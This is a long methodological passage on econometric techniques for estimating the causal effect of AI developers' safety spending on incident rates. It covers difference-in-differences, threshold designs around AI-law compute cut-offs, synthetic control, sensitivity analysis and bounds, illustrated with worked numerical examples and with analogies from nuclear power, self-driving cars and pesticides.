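| Incidents per million hours of use | Year before the law | Year after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers the law covers | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Other developers | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Gap between the groups | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The covered developers still have a higher incident rate than the other developers after the law, so comparing the two groups only after the law makes it look harmful. The covered developers' rate fell by 3, but this may overstate the law's benefit, because something other than the law was lowering rates at the other developers. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other developers' fall of 1 and attributes the remaining 2 to the law.

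This is right if the covered developers' rate would also have fallen by 1 without the law. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It can hold even if one group is always more dangerous or more careful than the other, which makes the method attractive here. But nobody can observe what the covered developers' rate would have been without the law.

The assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. The other developers' rate fell by 12.5%. If the covered developers' rate would have fallen by the same percentage without the law, it would have reached 10.5, and the law prevented 1.5 incidents per million hours instead of 2. The analyst should choose between absolute and percentage changes before seeing the results.

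Either figure is the effect of the law, so the analyst divides it by the extra spending the law caused to get the effect of safety spending. If spending rose by $20 million more at the covered developers than at the others, a reduction of 2 incidents per million hours means that each extra $10 million prevented 1 incident per million hours. This calculation uses the law as an instrument, so it fails if the law also reduces incidents in some other way, for example by delaying releases.

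### Developers that act early

Companies often know a law is coming. California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so a developer could have started preparing well before the signing.

Suppose the covered developers' usual rate was 13, and early preparation had already cut it to 12 in the year before the law. The law's full effect is then a reduction of 3, but the table shows only 2. The estimate can also be too large if developers rush out risky models before the new duties begin, which raises the rate in the baseline year.

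The usual remedy for anticipation is to end the baseline before anyone had reason to react. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) calls the underlying assumption "limited anticipation". An older baseline gives the groups more time to diverge for other reasons, so reducing the bias from anticipation can increase the bias from non-parallel trends. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) offers a way to examine how much both could matter at once.

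The change made by the EU's AI Act is hard to date because the Act takes effect in stages. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The European Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026, and providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### Laws that follow bad years

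Lawmakers often act after a run of incidents, and part of any such run is bad luck that would have passed anyway. Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, simulated this problem with 10 million cases for each of three processes. Outcomes varied around a stable level in one process and a drifting level in another. In both, parallel trends failed whenever bad outcomes made treatment more likely, because the treated cases tended to improve on their own.

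The third process was a random walk, in which each outcome starts from the last one and has no tendency to return to an earlier level. Parallel trends then held if the comparison group contained every case not yet treated, but failed if the group contained only cases that were never treated, because their outcomes had stayed good. Incident rates at AI developers may drift as models become more capable, but luck also affects them, so they probably don't follow a pure random walk. Shahn's rule of thumb is that difference-in-differences is better suited to estimating a policy's unintended effects than its effect on the problem it was meant to solve.

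Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, derive the conditions the method needs to work. If the analyst assumes nothing about why some units receive the treatment, parallel trends requires every unit's untreated outcome to change by exactly the same amount. If the decision to treat a unit depends only on what was known beforehand, the requirement is weaker, and each unit's untreated outcome need only be expected to stay as far above or below the average as it is now.

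They also give a simple formula for the bias when that requirement fails. Let *ρ* be the share of the gap between the groups that would normally remain a year later. The bias is then

(*ρ* − 1) × the gap before the law.

The gap in the table is 4. If three quarters of such a gap usually remains, the bias is −1, which is half the apparent effect. An analyst can estimate *ρ* from earlier years when no law changed.

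Under the formula, an analyst would choose comparison developers that started with the same incident rate, but one year of records is a poor basis for matching. Suppose a covered developer usually has 12 incidents per million hours, and the analyst matches it to one that usually has 8 but had 12 in an unlucky year. The second developer's rate will probably fall back to 8, so a useful law could look harmful. Matching on several years of records, or on characteristics such as model capability, is safer. In a reanalysis of an American job-training programme, Ghanem and colleagues found that the difference-in-differences estimate was far from the experimental result when it left out such characteristics, and closer when it included them.

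Most analysts also check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law. The check can reveal a serious problem, but with few incidents it will often miss one.

### When the comparison group changes too

A law can affect developers it doesn't cover. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one company that creates a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator sets a minimum safety level only for the second company, the creator can do less safety work and leave the other to make up the difference.

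Their simplest equations show how badly this can mislead an analyst. Suppose that each unit of safety in the final product brings in 4 units of revenue, that the companies share revenue equally, and that adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit and the product reaches 2. If the regulator requires the adapting company to bring the product to at least 1.9, the creator does best by adding nothing and the adapting company adds all 1.9, so the product's safety falls slightly, from 2 to 1.9.

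The regulated company's contribution rose by 0.9, while the unregulated company's fell by 1. Difference-in-differences on their safety contributions would give an estimated gain of 1.9. This theoretical result depends on the regulator setting a low minimum for only one of the companies, but it is still a reason to examine what unregulated companies did before using them for comparison.

### Different starting dates

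Developers often adopt the same measure at different times, which economists call staggered adoption. In the following example, a new monitor prevents 1 incident per million hours in its first year and 3 in its second, and nothing else changes.

| Incidents per million hours | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, monitor from year 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Developer B, monitor from year 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

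For years the standard approach was a regression with one coefficient for the monitor and separate terms for each developer and year. In this example the coefficient is exactly zero, because the regression combines two comparisons that cancel. In year 2, A's incidents fall by 1 while B's stay the same, which gives the correct effect of −1. In year 3, B's incidents fall by 1, but A's fall by 2 because its monitor is still getting more effective. Since the regression uses A as the unaffected developer in that year, the second comparison wrongly implies that B's monitor added 1 incident.

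Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period:

effect(*g*, *t*) = change in group *g* − change in the comparison group.

Here *g* is the period in which the group adopted, and both changes run from the period just before adoption to period *t*. The comparison group contains only units that haven't adopted by *t*. The analyst then averages the effects to suit the estimand. In the example, the method gives −1 for A in year 2. It can't estimate an effect for year 3, because both developers have the monitor by then. If a third developer had no monitor and stayed at 10, the year 3 estimates would be −3 for A and −1 for B.

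*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applied a related method to open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times. It matched them with similar projects and used an estimator designed for staggered adoption. There are too few leading AI developers to study in the same way. State laws also provide less variation in timing than their different dates suggest, because they mostly cover the same few companies. The method would be better suited to a monitor that one company introduces in different teams in different months.

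### Building a comparison developer

When a change affects only one developer, there may be no single rival similar enough to compare it with. The synthetic control method instead uses a weighted average of several rivals. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average tracks the affected developer before the change, then compares the two afterwards.

In the best-known example, Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller studied the tobacco tax and anti-smoking programme that California introduced in 1989. Their synthetic California was a mix of five states, with the largest weights on Utah and Nevada. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic version.

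To judge whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the analysis for each of the 38 comparison states, as if that state had introduced the programme. California had the largest gap of the 39 states, relative to how closely each state's synthetic version had matched it beforehand. If the programme had no effect, California would have a 1 in 39 chance, or 2.6%, of ranking first.

Among five AI developers, the affected one would rank first by chance one time in five, so this test could never give a p-value below 20%, however large the effect. Reaching 5% would take 20 developers. The largest developers may also be impossible to match. If one has 20 incidents per million hours and none of the others has more than 12, no weighted average of the others can reach 20.

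### When only a few developers change

Standard significance tests are worse in this situation because they fail without warning. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated comparisons between a few treated units and 100 untreated ones in which the treatment had no effect, so the test should have reported an effect 5% of the time.

| Treated units | How often the test reported an effect |
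|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

The cause is easiest to see with one treated unit, which the regression fits perfectly. That unit then appears to have no random variation, so the standard error reflects only the variation among the other 100. The conditions were also favourable, since the outcomes followed a bell curve and varied equally in both groups.

One alternative is to assume that chance makes the treated developer's incident rate vary as much as the other developers' rates, and to estimate that variation from the other developers. This works best with many comparison developers of similar size, because a small developer's rate varies more than a large one's. Another alternative is to use the treated developer's own history, which requires many periods and a rate that varies in a stable way. Weekly logs could supply the periods, but stability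 is doubtful when a company replaces its models every few months.

Chance incidents at different developers are also correlated, since a flaw in widely used software could cause incidents at several of them in the same week. Alvarez and Ferman (2020), in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation*, show that some of the methods designed for few treated units still work despite such correlation when there is a single treated unit, but can fail when there are two or more. They propose alternatives that have wider intervals or require stronger assumptions.

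### Nuclear plants under new owners

The American nuclear industry comes closer to the ideal. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that price-regulated utilities then sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would compromise safety to raise profits.

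Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. The sales happened at different times, with a median date of 2001, so she aligned the reactors by time since sale and removed industry-wide changes in each quarter. She also controlled for technology and size.

Safety improved at the reactors that changed hands. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports falls in fires, workers' exposure to radiation, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Over the same period, generation rose by about 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so incidents fell even more per unit of electricity than in total.

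Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of shutdown costs a competitive owner a lot of profit, while a regulated utility could pass many of its costs on to customers. She stresses that this incentive to operate safely depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants.

The study is more credible than anything an analyst could do with AI developers today. States restructured their markets mainly because of electricity prices, so the sales were not a response to reactor accidents. Owners sold about fifty reactors and kept about fifty. All of them used mature technology that changed little around the date of sale, and a single federal regulator recorded incidents at both groups under the same rules. An equivalent AI study would have a handful of developers, products that change every few months, and a law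 passed because of the incidents.

Even so, economists dispute the result. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Serious incidents at reactors are rare, and she had described the estimates as noisy, so it is not surprising that two years of data could matter this much.

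Neither analysis found the deterioration that policymakers had feared, but the size of any improvement is uncertain. The study also estimates the combined effect of new owners and new incentives. Davis and Wolfram note that the sales left three companies controlling more than a third of capacity, so larger and more experienced operators may explain part of the change. No reactor in the data had a catastrophe, so Hausman has to assume that fewer small incidents mean a lower risk of disaster.

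### Seventeen events in self-driving

Abraham and colleagues used a simpler method to study AI incidents. They listed 17 events in the history of self-driving cars: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the average monthly level of media-reported incidents, which they call risk, in the six months before with that in the six months after. They expected risk to rise after nine of the events and fall after the other eight.

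| Expectation | Lower risk afterwards | Little change | Higher risk afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Lower risk | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The expectations were wrong slightly more often than right, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Abraham and colleagues attribute the pattern to a rapid response cycle, in which a fatal crash leads companies to stop testing almost at once, so a six-month window contains both the crash and the response. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, the company suspended testing within nine days, and risk over the following six months was 0.68 standard deviations lower than before. Because the crash and the suspension fall in the same month, no analysis of monthly data could separate their effects.

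This explanation is plausible for Uber, but chance could have produced the whole table. The database contains only about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month. With six months on each side, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is at least 1.8 standard deviations, which is about 1.6 incidents a month, or two and a half times the average. After correcting for 17 tests, the change would have to be even larger.

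The analysis also had no comparison group, and its outcome was press coverage. When Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, media-reported risk rose by 0.37 standard deviations, even though the company's officially reported collisions fell to almost zero. Shorter windows would help separate an accident from the response to it, but they would contain even fewer incidents. It would be better to use daily records of each company's miles and collisions, with unaffected companies for comparison.

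### Cut-offs in AI laws

A threshold design compares cases just above and just below the cut-off where a rule starts to apply. The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A model slightly above that line is probably about as dangerous as one slightly below it, so a sudden drop in incidents just above the line would suggest that the duties work.

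The drop in incidents has to be measured at the threshold. Suppose each doubling of training computation adds 2 incidents per million hours, and the duties that apply above the threshold prevent 3. If the models above the threshold used on average twice as much computation as those below it, the difference between the two groups' average incident rates is −1. Fitting a separate trend on each side and measuring the gap between the trends at the threshold gives the correct effect of −3.

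| Law | Cut-off | Main duties above it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| California's SB 53, frontier developers | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications | Publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
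| California's SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 also uses cut-offs for computing power and revenue. If two states set the same cut-offs, an analyst can estimate only the joint effect of their laws. Comparing the states would not separate the two effects, because a developer usually sells the same model in both.

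Few developers are near these cut-offs. California's $500 million revenue cut-off matters only to companies that can afford to train a frontier model, and such companies can grow very fast. At the rate Anthropic's revenue grew in the year to mid-2026, a developer could go from $100 million one year to $1.4 billion the next, with no year near the cut-off. The computing cut-offs are more promising because one developer may train many models, but models from the same company share its staff and practices, so they are not independent cases.

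Developers can also choose which side of the threshold to be on. A company that wants to avoid the EU's duties might stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the companies that do this are the least careful, models just below the threshold will have more incidents than those just above it, even if the duties achieve nothing. In 2008, Justin McCrary proposed a test for such behaviour that checks whether unusually many cases sit on one side of the threshold. With only a dozen models near the threshold, the test would detect only blatant avoidance.

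The EU's threshold allows exceptions. A provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the duties to a model below it. If the share of models under the duties rises from 10% just below the threshold to 90% just above, the analyst divides the drop in incidents by 0.8, using the threshold as an instrument. Errors in the computing figures are harder to correct, because developers rarely publish exact amounts. If a quarter of the models near the threshold on each side belong on the other, the apparent drop is half the true one.

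The laws also change which incidents people hear about. Developers above California's thresholds must report critical incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns, so recorded incidents could rise even if the true number fell. The analyst needs an outcome recorded the same way above and below the thresholds, which rules out mandatory reports that only developers above them file.

Finally, the rules may change little at the companies they target. OpenAI has had its Preparedness Framework since 2023, before any law required one. If crossing a threshold hardly affects safety spending, the threshold is a weak instrument, and the lack of a drop in incidents is almost no evidence of whether spending works.

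A developer's internal cut-offs could be more useful. If a company gives extra protection to every training environment with a risk score above 70, it may have hundreds of environments that scored between 65 and 75. The analyst would need the original scores, because staff might revise a 71 to a 69 to avoid the extra work.

### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic had exact dates and affected large amounts of work, but they are poor natural experiments because both companies acted in response to incidents or what they had learned from them. The weeks before a pause are therefore likely to be unusually bad, and some improvement would probably have followed without one. Rival companies are also a poor comparison group, since OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs.

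A pause also reduces exposure. Suppose a company's agents normally work 1 million hours a week and cause five incidents, and a pause cuts this to 100,000 hours. We would expect half an incident that week even if each hour is no safer than before. If the company records none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 30 per million hours, six times the old rate. A week without incidents during a pause is therefore almost no evidence that the systems have become safer. The pause may also only delay some incidents, because the paused runs resume and the resulting models still reach customers.

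Any estimate of the effect of safety spending would have to use data from after work resumed. By then OpenAI had also introduced new monitoring, tightened security and reviewed the affected workloads, and staff were presumably more alert. If incidents per agent-hour fell, outsiders could not tell from the records available to them which of these changes was responsible.

An analyst inside OpenAI could make a better estimate. The company reviewed its research workloads one at a time before letting them restart, so different workloads probably received new protections on different dates. For each workload, the analyst would need the daily agent-hours, the date of every change, the risk rating before the pause, and the reason for its place in the queue. If the order depended on which reviewer was free, workloads still running under the old rules could serve as a comparison for those that had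 changed. If managers cleared the safest workloads first, the early ones would look safer even if the new protections had no effect. Workloads that were not running had no exposure, so they could not serve as a comparison.

OpenAI's new monitoring might offer a cleaner case because it needs a lot of computing power. If a chip shortage delayed it for some teams while they kept working, the delay would be unrelated to danger. Running the new monitor over stored logs from before the change would keep better detection from being mistaken for a rise in incidents.

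Anthropic paused only its riskier training environments, so the line between these and the rest could serve as an internal cut-off. Environments just below the line kept running, while similar ones just above it stopped and may have returned with stronger safeguards. Comparing how each group's incident rate changed from before the pause to after the restart would remove lasting differences between the groups. The analyst would still have to check whether engineers also fixed the environments that kept running, as they might well do in a company-wide review.

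## Modelling the spending decision, sensitivity analysis and bounds

If an analyst finds no instrument, law or cut-off that changes safety spending for reasons unrelated to danger, three options remain. The analyst can model how developers choose their budgets, use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much a hidden danger would change the result, or use bounds to report the full range of effects that the records allow. Modelling the choice gives a single estimate but needs the strongest assumptions of the three, while bounds need the weakest but give a range that may be too wide to use.

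### What a budget reveals

Suppose a developer expects a system to cause *D* incidents if it spends nothing on safety, and each incident would cost it *L*. Spending *S* leaves *D* × e^(−*θS*) incidents, where *θ* measures how well safety work protects. With all money in units of $10 million, the developer wants to minimise its spending plus its expected losses:

*S* + *L* × *D* × e^(−*θS*).

This total is lowest when the next dollar of spending saves exactly a dollar of expected loss, which means that *θ* × *L* × *D* × e^(−*θS*) = 1. Rearranging gives the danger that the developer must have perceived:

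*D* = e^(*θS*) ÷ (*θL*).

If *θ* is 1 and an incident costs $10 million, a developer that spends $20 million on a system must be expecting it to cause about 7 incidents without protection, and one that spends $30 million must be expecting 20. The analyst can adjust for this perceived risk even though it isn't in the developer's records.

By the same equation, the number of incidents left after the spending is 1/(*θL*). This is one for both systems, so spending and incidents are unrelated, as in Friedman's thermostat. The analyst assumes that the developer spends until costs and savings balance. Since an incident costs $10 million, spending at the margin must then prevent one incident per $10 million, whatever the records contain. A model of this kind therefore cannot show whether the last dollar of safety spending was worth it. The records do help to estimate *θ*, and with it the value of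 the earlier dollars. If two incidents remained instead of one, *θ* would be 0.5.

### Olley and Pakes on unobserved productivity

Economists who study factories have a similar problem. A well-run plant produces more from the same inputs and also hires more workers, which makes labour look more productive than it is. Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes proposed a solution in a 1996 study of American telecommunications equipment makers. Managers know how productive their plant is and invest more when it is productive, so two plants with the same age, capital and investment should be equally productive. The analyst can then compare their output and employment to estimate labour's contribution. This method lowered the estimate.

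Their assumption is weaker than the one in the equations above, because investment has to rise with productivity but managers don't have to balance costs and savings exactly. The method also uses investment to infer what managers know, and then estimates the effect of a different decision, hiring. An analyst who uses the safety budget both to infer risk and as the treatment has no comparison to make, because systems with the same inferred risk also have the same budget. Daniel Ackerberg, Kevin Caves and Garth Frazer raised a related objection to the original method in 2015. If hiring depends on the same information as investment, plants with equal investment may not differ in hiring either.

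A developer's records might contain a suitable second decision, such as how long it delayed a release. If delays in the running example depend only on perceived risk, comparing systems with equal delays gives the true effect of −0.5. If delays also depend on commercial pressure, they are a noisy proxy for perceived risk, and noise with a variance of 0.25 brings the estimate back to −0.21. The method also fails if the budget affects the delay, for example because a larger safety team asked for more time to test.

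### Pesticides and the shape of the damage function

Farmers spray more when pests are worse, and economists have tried to estimate the value of pesticides from farm records since the 1960s. *The Econometrics of Damage Control* (Lichtenberg and Zilberman, working paper 1985, published 1986) objected to the standard equation, which assumed that 1% more pesticide always raises the harvest by the same percentage. Fertiliser raises the largest harvest a field could give, but a pesticide only raises the share of that harvest that the farmer keeps. The share can't exceed 100%, so the benefit of more spraying must eventually shrink quickly.

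The difference matters most when use is already heavy. Suppose one unit of filtering stops 63% of attacks on an AI system, and each further unit stops 63% of those that remain. Four units then stop 98%, and at that point the share stopped is rising at a rate of only 1.8 percentage points per unit. A standard curve that passes through the correct values at one and four units would put the rate at 7.8 points, more than four times too high. Lichtenberg and Zilberman think this error explains why a study of Canadian orchards estimated that the last dollar of pesticide earned about 12 dollars, when most other research suggested that farmers sprayed too much.

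They also show how to learn about the damage function from farmers' purchases. If farmers maximise profit, an analyst can use the way their pesticide use varies with revenue and the price of pesticide to infer how fast its benefit shrinks as they use more of it. An analyst could in principle do the same for AI developers, using safety budgets, revenue and the price of computing power, but the result would depend on developers choosing their safety budgets to maximise profit.

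A rising safety budget can mean that the safety work has become less effective, even when the underlying danger has not changed. Lichtenberg and Zilberman point out that when pests develop resistance, farmers usually spray more, and give up a chemical only when it has become so weak that an alternative is better. The developer in the equations behaves similarly. If it expects losses of $200 million without protection and *θ* is 1, it spends $30 million. If attackers adapt and *θ* halves, it spends $46 million. If *θ* falls to a twentieth of its original value, it spends nothing.

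### A 25-fold difference on potato plots

In *Pesticide Productivity*, Norwood and Marra (2003) looked at the bias from leaving pest populations out of the analysis. They describe two farms that have equal pests early in the season and spray equally. A second wave of pests then reaches only one farm, which sprays again. By harvest that farm has used more pesticide and lost more of its crop, so comparing the two makes pesticide look harmful however much the second spraying saved. They also note that identical farms facing the same prices would never spray the same pest population differently. The same lack of comparable cases made the safety budget useless as its own measure of risk.

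Norwood and Marra's data came from a research station in Maine, where 96 potato plots provided 143 yearly observations between 1991 and 1995. No usable insect counts from before each spraying survived, so they used the number of insecticide applications as a proxy. When their damage model left out the proxy, it implied that using 1% more insecticide than average would add about 9 pounds of potatoes per acre, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Including the proxy raised the estimate to about 219 pounds, 25 times as much. They repeated the comparison on 100 random resamples of the data, and the estimate with the proxy was higher every time. The standard equation also gave a higher estimate with the proxy.

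The corrected figure may be too high. The plots yielded about 28,000 pounds per acre on average, so 219 pounds is a 0.8% gain from 1% more insecticide, which is a lot for fields already under treatment. The number of applications is part of the treatment as well as a sign of pests. Holding it fixed means comparing plots by how much insecticide they received per application, and the effect of a larger dose may differ from the effect of more spraying. The experiment could provide a check, because the researchers sprayed about half of the plots when pests reached the usual level for treatment, and the rest only at twice that level and with smaller doses.

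Norwood and Marra acknowledge that theory doesn't settle the direction of the bias. Pests reduce the harvest, which makes spraying look less effective, but spraying also achieves more where there are more pests, which makes it look more effective. Good soil and good management can add further upward bias. The safest remedy is to measure the pests, and *Modeling for pesticide productivity measurement* (2002) shows how to add the pest population to a damage function when leaving it out would cause bias. Similarly, estimating the effect of AI developers' safety spending requires a record of the danger, which a better functional form can't replace.

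### Do AI developers choose budgets this way?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* derives the same rule from a model of the AI industry. Each of the competing firms that build on a provider's model buys safety training until another training example would cost as much as it saves by preventing accidents. In the version where accidents fall in proportion to the amount of training data, a firm that does any safety training of its own brings the total to

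√(*b* × *A* ÷ *λ*),

where *b* is the accident cost per unit of output without extra training, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its costs, and *λ* is the price of a training example.

Spending data therefore identify only *b* × *A*, the danger multiplied by the commercial stakes. Doubling either one raises spending by 41%. If a product's customer base doubled while its danger stayed the same, an analyst who treated the budget as a measure of danger alone would wrongly conclude that the danger had doubled.

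Competition changes *A* too. If products are half interchangeable in the model's terms, going from two competing firms to five lowers the total safety training behind each product by 17%. The analyst would infer that danger had fallen by 32%, although it had not changed. A firm may also spend nothing because the provider has already done enough, so the analyst can infer from a budget of zero only that the danger is below some level. To correct for all this, the analyst needs records of market size, competitors and the provider's own safety work.

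The model assumes that companies maximise profit but doesn't test whether they do. It covers routine accidents, such as toxic replies or bad advice, but not catastrophic risk. It also fits internal safety frameworks poorly, because a company that must meet a fixed standard before release doesn't stop spending on safety at the point where another dollar would save only a dollar in losses.

Developers can also misjudge danger. This does little harm if the analyst only needs to know what the developer believed, since those beliefs drove the spending, but it greatly affects the inferred size of the effect. If a developer believes a system is half as dangerous as it is, the developer stops spending too early, and the last dollars spent prevent two incidents per $10 million where the analyst infers one.

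When incidents also harm outsiders, the correct loss to use in the equations is the one the developer expects to bear, including lost customers and fines. Companies rarely publish this figure. Suppose each incident costs the developer $10 million and outsiders $90 million. The developer stops increasing safety spending once preventing another incident would cost more than $10 million, although the public would benefit from paying up to $100 million. If the analyst used the full $100 million, the estimated marginal effect would be a tenth of the true one.

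With more than one developer, the same danger can lead to different levels of care. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the firms ignore all other harm. Both race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer. The firms choose speed rather than safety budgets, but if budgets behave similarly, two equally worried developers could spend very different amounts.

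For AI developers, then, the dollar-for-dollar rule is too doubtful to support an estimate by itself. The weaker assumption, that a developer takes more care over a system it considers more dangerous, is more plausible within one company than across companies, because competition and the cost of an incident vary less.

### How strong would the hidden danger have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the hidden danger would have to be to change the conclusion, without measuring the danger itself. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning against the theory that some inherited trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so a trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait.

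In the running example, the plain slope is +0.17. Suppose the analyst knows from budget files that spending rises one for one with the developer's risk score (*a* = 1) and that this accounts for two thirds of the variation in spending. The bias formula then gives

true effect = 0.17 − 0.67 × *g*.

The unknown *g* is the number of incidents per million hours that one point on the risk score represents. If the analyst can argue that *g* lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the true effect lies between −0.83 and −0.17. Spending would have no effect if *g* were 0.25 and would be harmful if *g* were lower. The share of spending that responds to risk may also be uncertain.

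| Share of spending variation that follows risk | *g* = 0.25 | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.04 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 67% | 0 | −0.17 | −0.50 | −0.83 |
| 80% | −0.03 | −0.23 | −0.63 | −1.03 |

These figures do not account for sampling error. With 100 developer-quarters, the confidence interval for the plain slope runs from −0.02 to +0.35, which widens the range in the middle row from [−0.83, −0.17] to [−1.02, +0.02]. More data would remove the extra width but not the original range.

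The analyst needs to justify the range for *g* with evidence from outside the spending records. They could compare the number of incidents from systems with different scores but the same safeguards, or ask the people who assigned the scores what a point was meant to represent. It is best to fix the range before calculating the effect, because an analyst who chooses *g* afterwards can reach almost any conclusion.

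### Comparing a hidden factor with a measured one

Often the analyst doesn't know *a* or *g*. In 2020 Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a version of the calculation that replaces them with two percentages. Let *p* be the share of the variation in spending that the hidden factor explains, and *q* the share of the variation in incidents that it explains once the regression has accounted for spending. The size of the bias is

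√(*q* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × *σ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the incidents that spending doesn't explain, divided by the standard deviation of spending. The analyst can calculate *σ* from the records. In the running example it is 0.94, *p* is 67% and *q* is 25%, so the bias is 0.67, the same as before.

Cinelli and Hazlett also propose a single-number summary called the robustness value. For the slope of +0.17 it is 16%, so a hidden factor that explained 16% of the variation in both spending and the remaining incidents could reduce the slope to zero. Danger could easily explain that much of the variation in safety spending, so the positive slope is not evidence that spending causes harm.

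Analysts judge how strong a hidden factor might plausibly be by comparing it with a measured one. Suppose the records include a rough capability score that has a 0.45 correlation with underlying risk. Adjusting for the score lowers the estimate from +0.17 to +0.12. A hidden factor as strong as the score could lower it to about +0.05, and one twice as strong could lower it to −0.04. An analyst might report that the sign is uncertain and the effect is probably small.

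That would be badly wrong, because the true effect is −0.5. The score explains 13% of the variation in spending and 2% of the remaining variation in incidents. The danger it misses explains 62% of the variation then left in spending and 24% of that left in incidents. A weak measure is a misleading benchmark, so the analyst should use whatever developers rely on most when setting budgets.

Emily Oster's method, published in 2019, uses the movement of the estimate itself. If adding a measured factor moves the estimate while explaining little of the outcome, hidden factors of the same kind could move it a long way. In its simple form, with hidden factors as closely related to spending as measured ones, the calculation is

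adjusted estimate = *B* − (*A* − *B*) × (*M* − *R*₂) ÷ (*R*₂ − *R*₁).

Here *A* is the estimate without the capability score and *B* is the estimate with it. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of the variation in incidents that those two regressions explain. *M* is the share that a regression with every relevant factor would explain, and the analyst has to assume its value.

In the example, the two regressions explain 3.0% and 4.9% of the variation. A complete regression would explain 27%, with luck accounting for the rest. Setting *M* to 27% gives an estimate of exactly −0.5. Analysts often use Oster's rule of thumb instead, which sets *M* at 1.3 times *R*₂, or 6.4% here, and gives +0.08. The first estimate is exactly right because the capability score is a noisy measure of the missing danger. The second is wrong because *M* is too low. An analyst of AI incidents should try several values of *M*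 and explain how much of the variation could be luck. The method is also unsuited to other kinds of hidden factor. For example, if the capability score captures danger and the missing factor is a careful company culture, the correction may go in the wrong direction.

The same reasoning works for designs that remove nearly all the bias. If an instrument has a small direct effect on incidents, the analyst can recalculate the estimate for a range of sizes of that effect. The invented law seemed to prevent 2 incidents per million hours. If the gap between the two groups' rates could have changed by at most 1.5 without the law, then the law prevented between 0.5 and 3.5 incidents per million hours.

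### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski starts from the records alone and adds assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see what each contributes. In the earlier example of 200 rated systems, 17 of the 100 with large budgets had an incident within a year, as did 16 of the 100 with small budgets.

With small budgets, anywhere from none to all of the 100 large-budget systems might have had an incident, so the total with small budgets for every system would have been between 16 and 116 of the 200, or 8% to 58%. By the same reasoning, the share with large budgets for every system would have been between 8.5% and 58.5%. Large budgets therefore change the share of systems with an incident by somewhere between −49.5 (8.5 − 58) and +50.5 (58.5 − 8) percentage points.

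Without records, the change could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, so the records halve the range with no assumption about why developers spend. They still don't show whether large budgets help or harm. If the outcome is the number of incidents, the records alone put no limit on the change, because that number has no maximum. The analyst has to use a yes-or-no outcome, as here, or assume a maximum.

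| Assumption | Largest reduction | Smallest reduction, or increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | −49.5 | +50.5 |
| A large budget never causes an incident | −49.5 | 0 |
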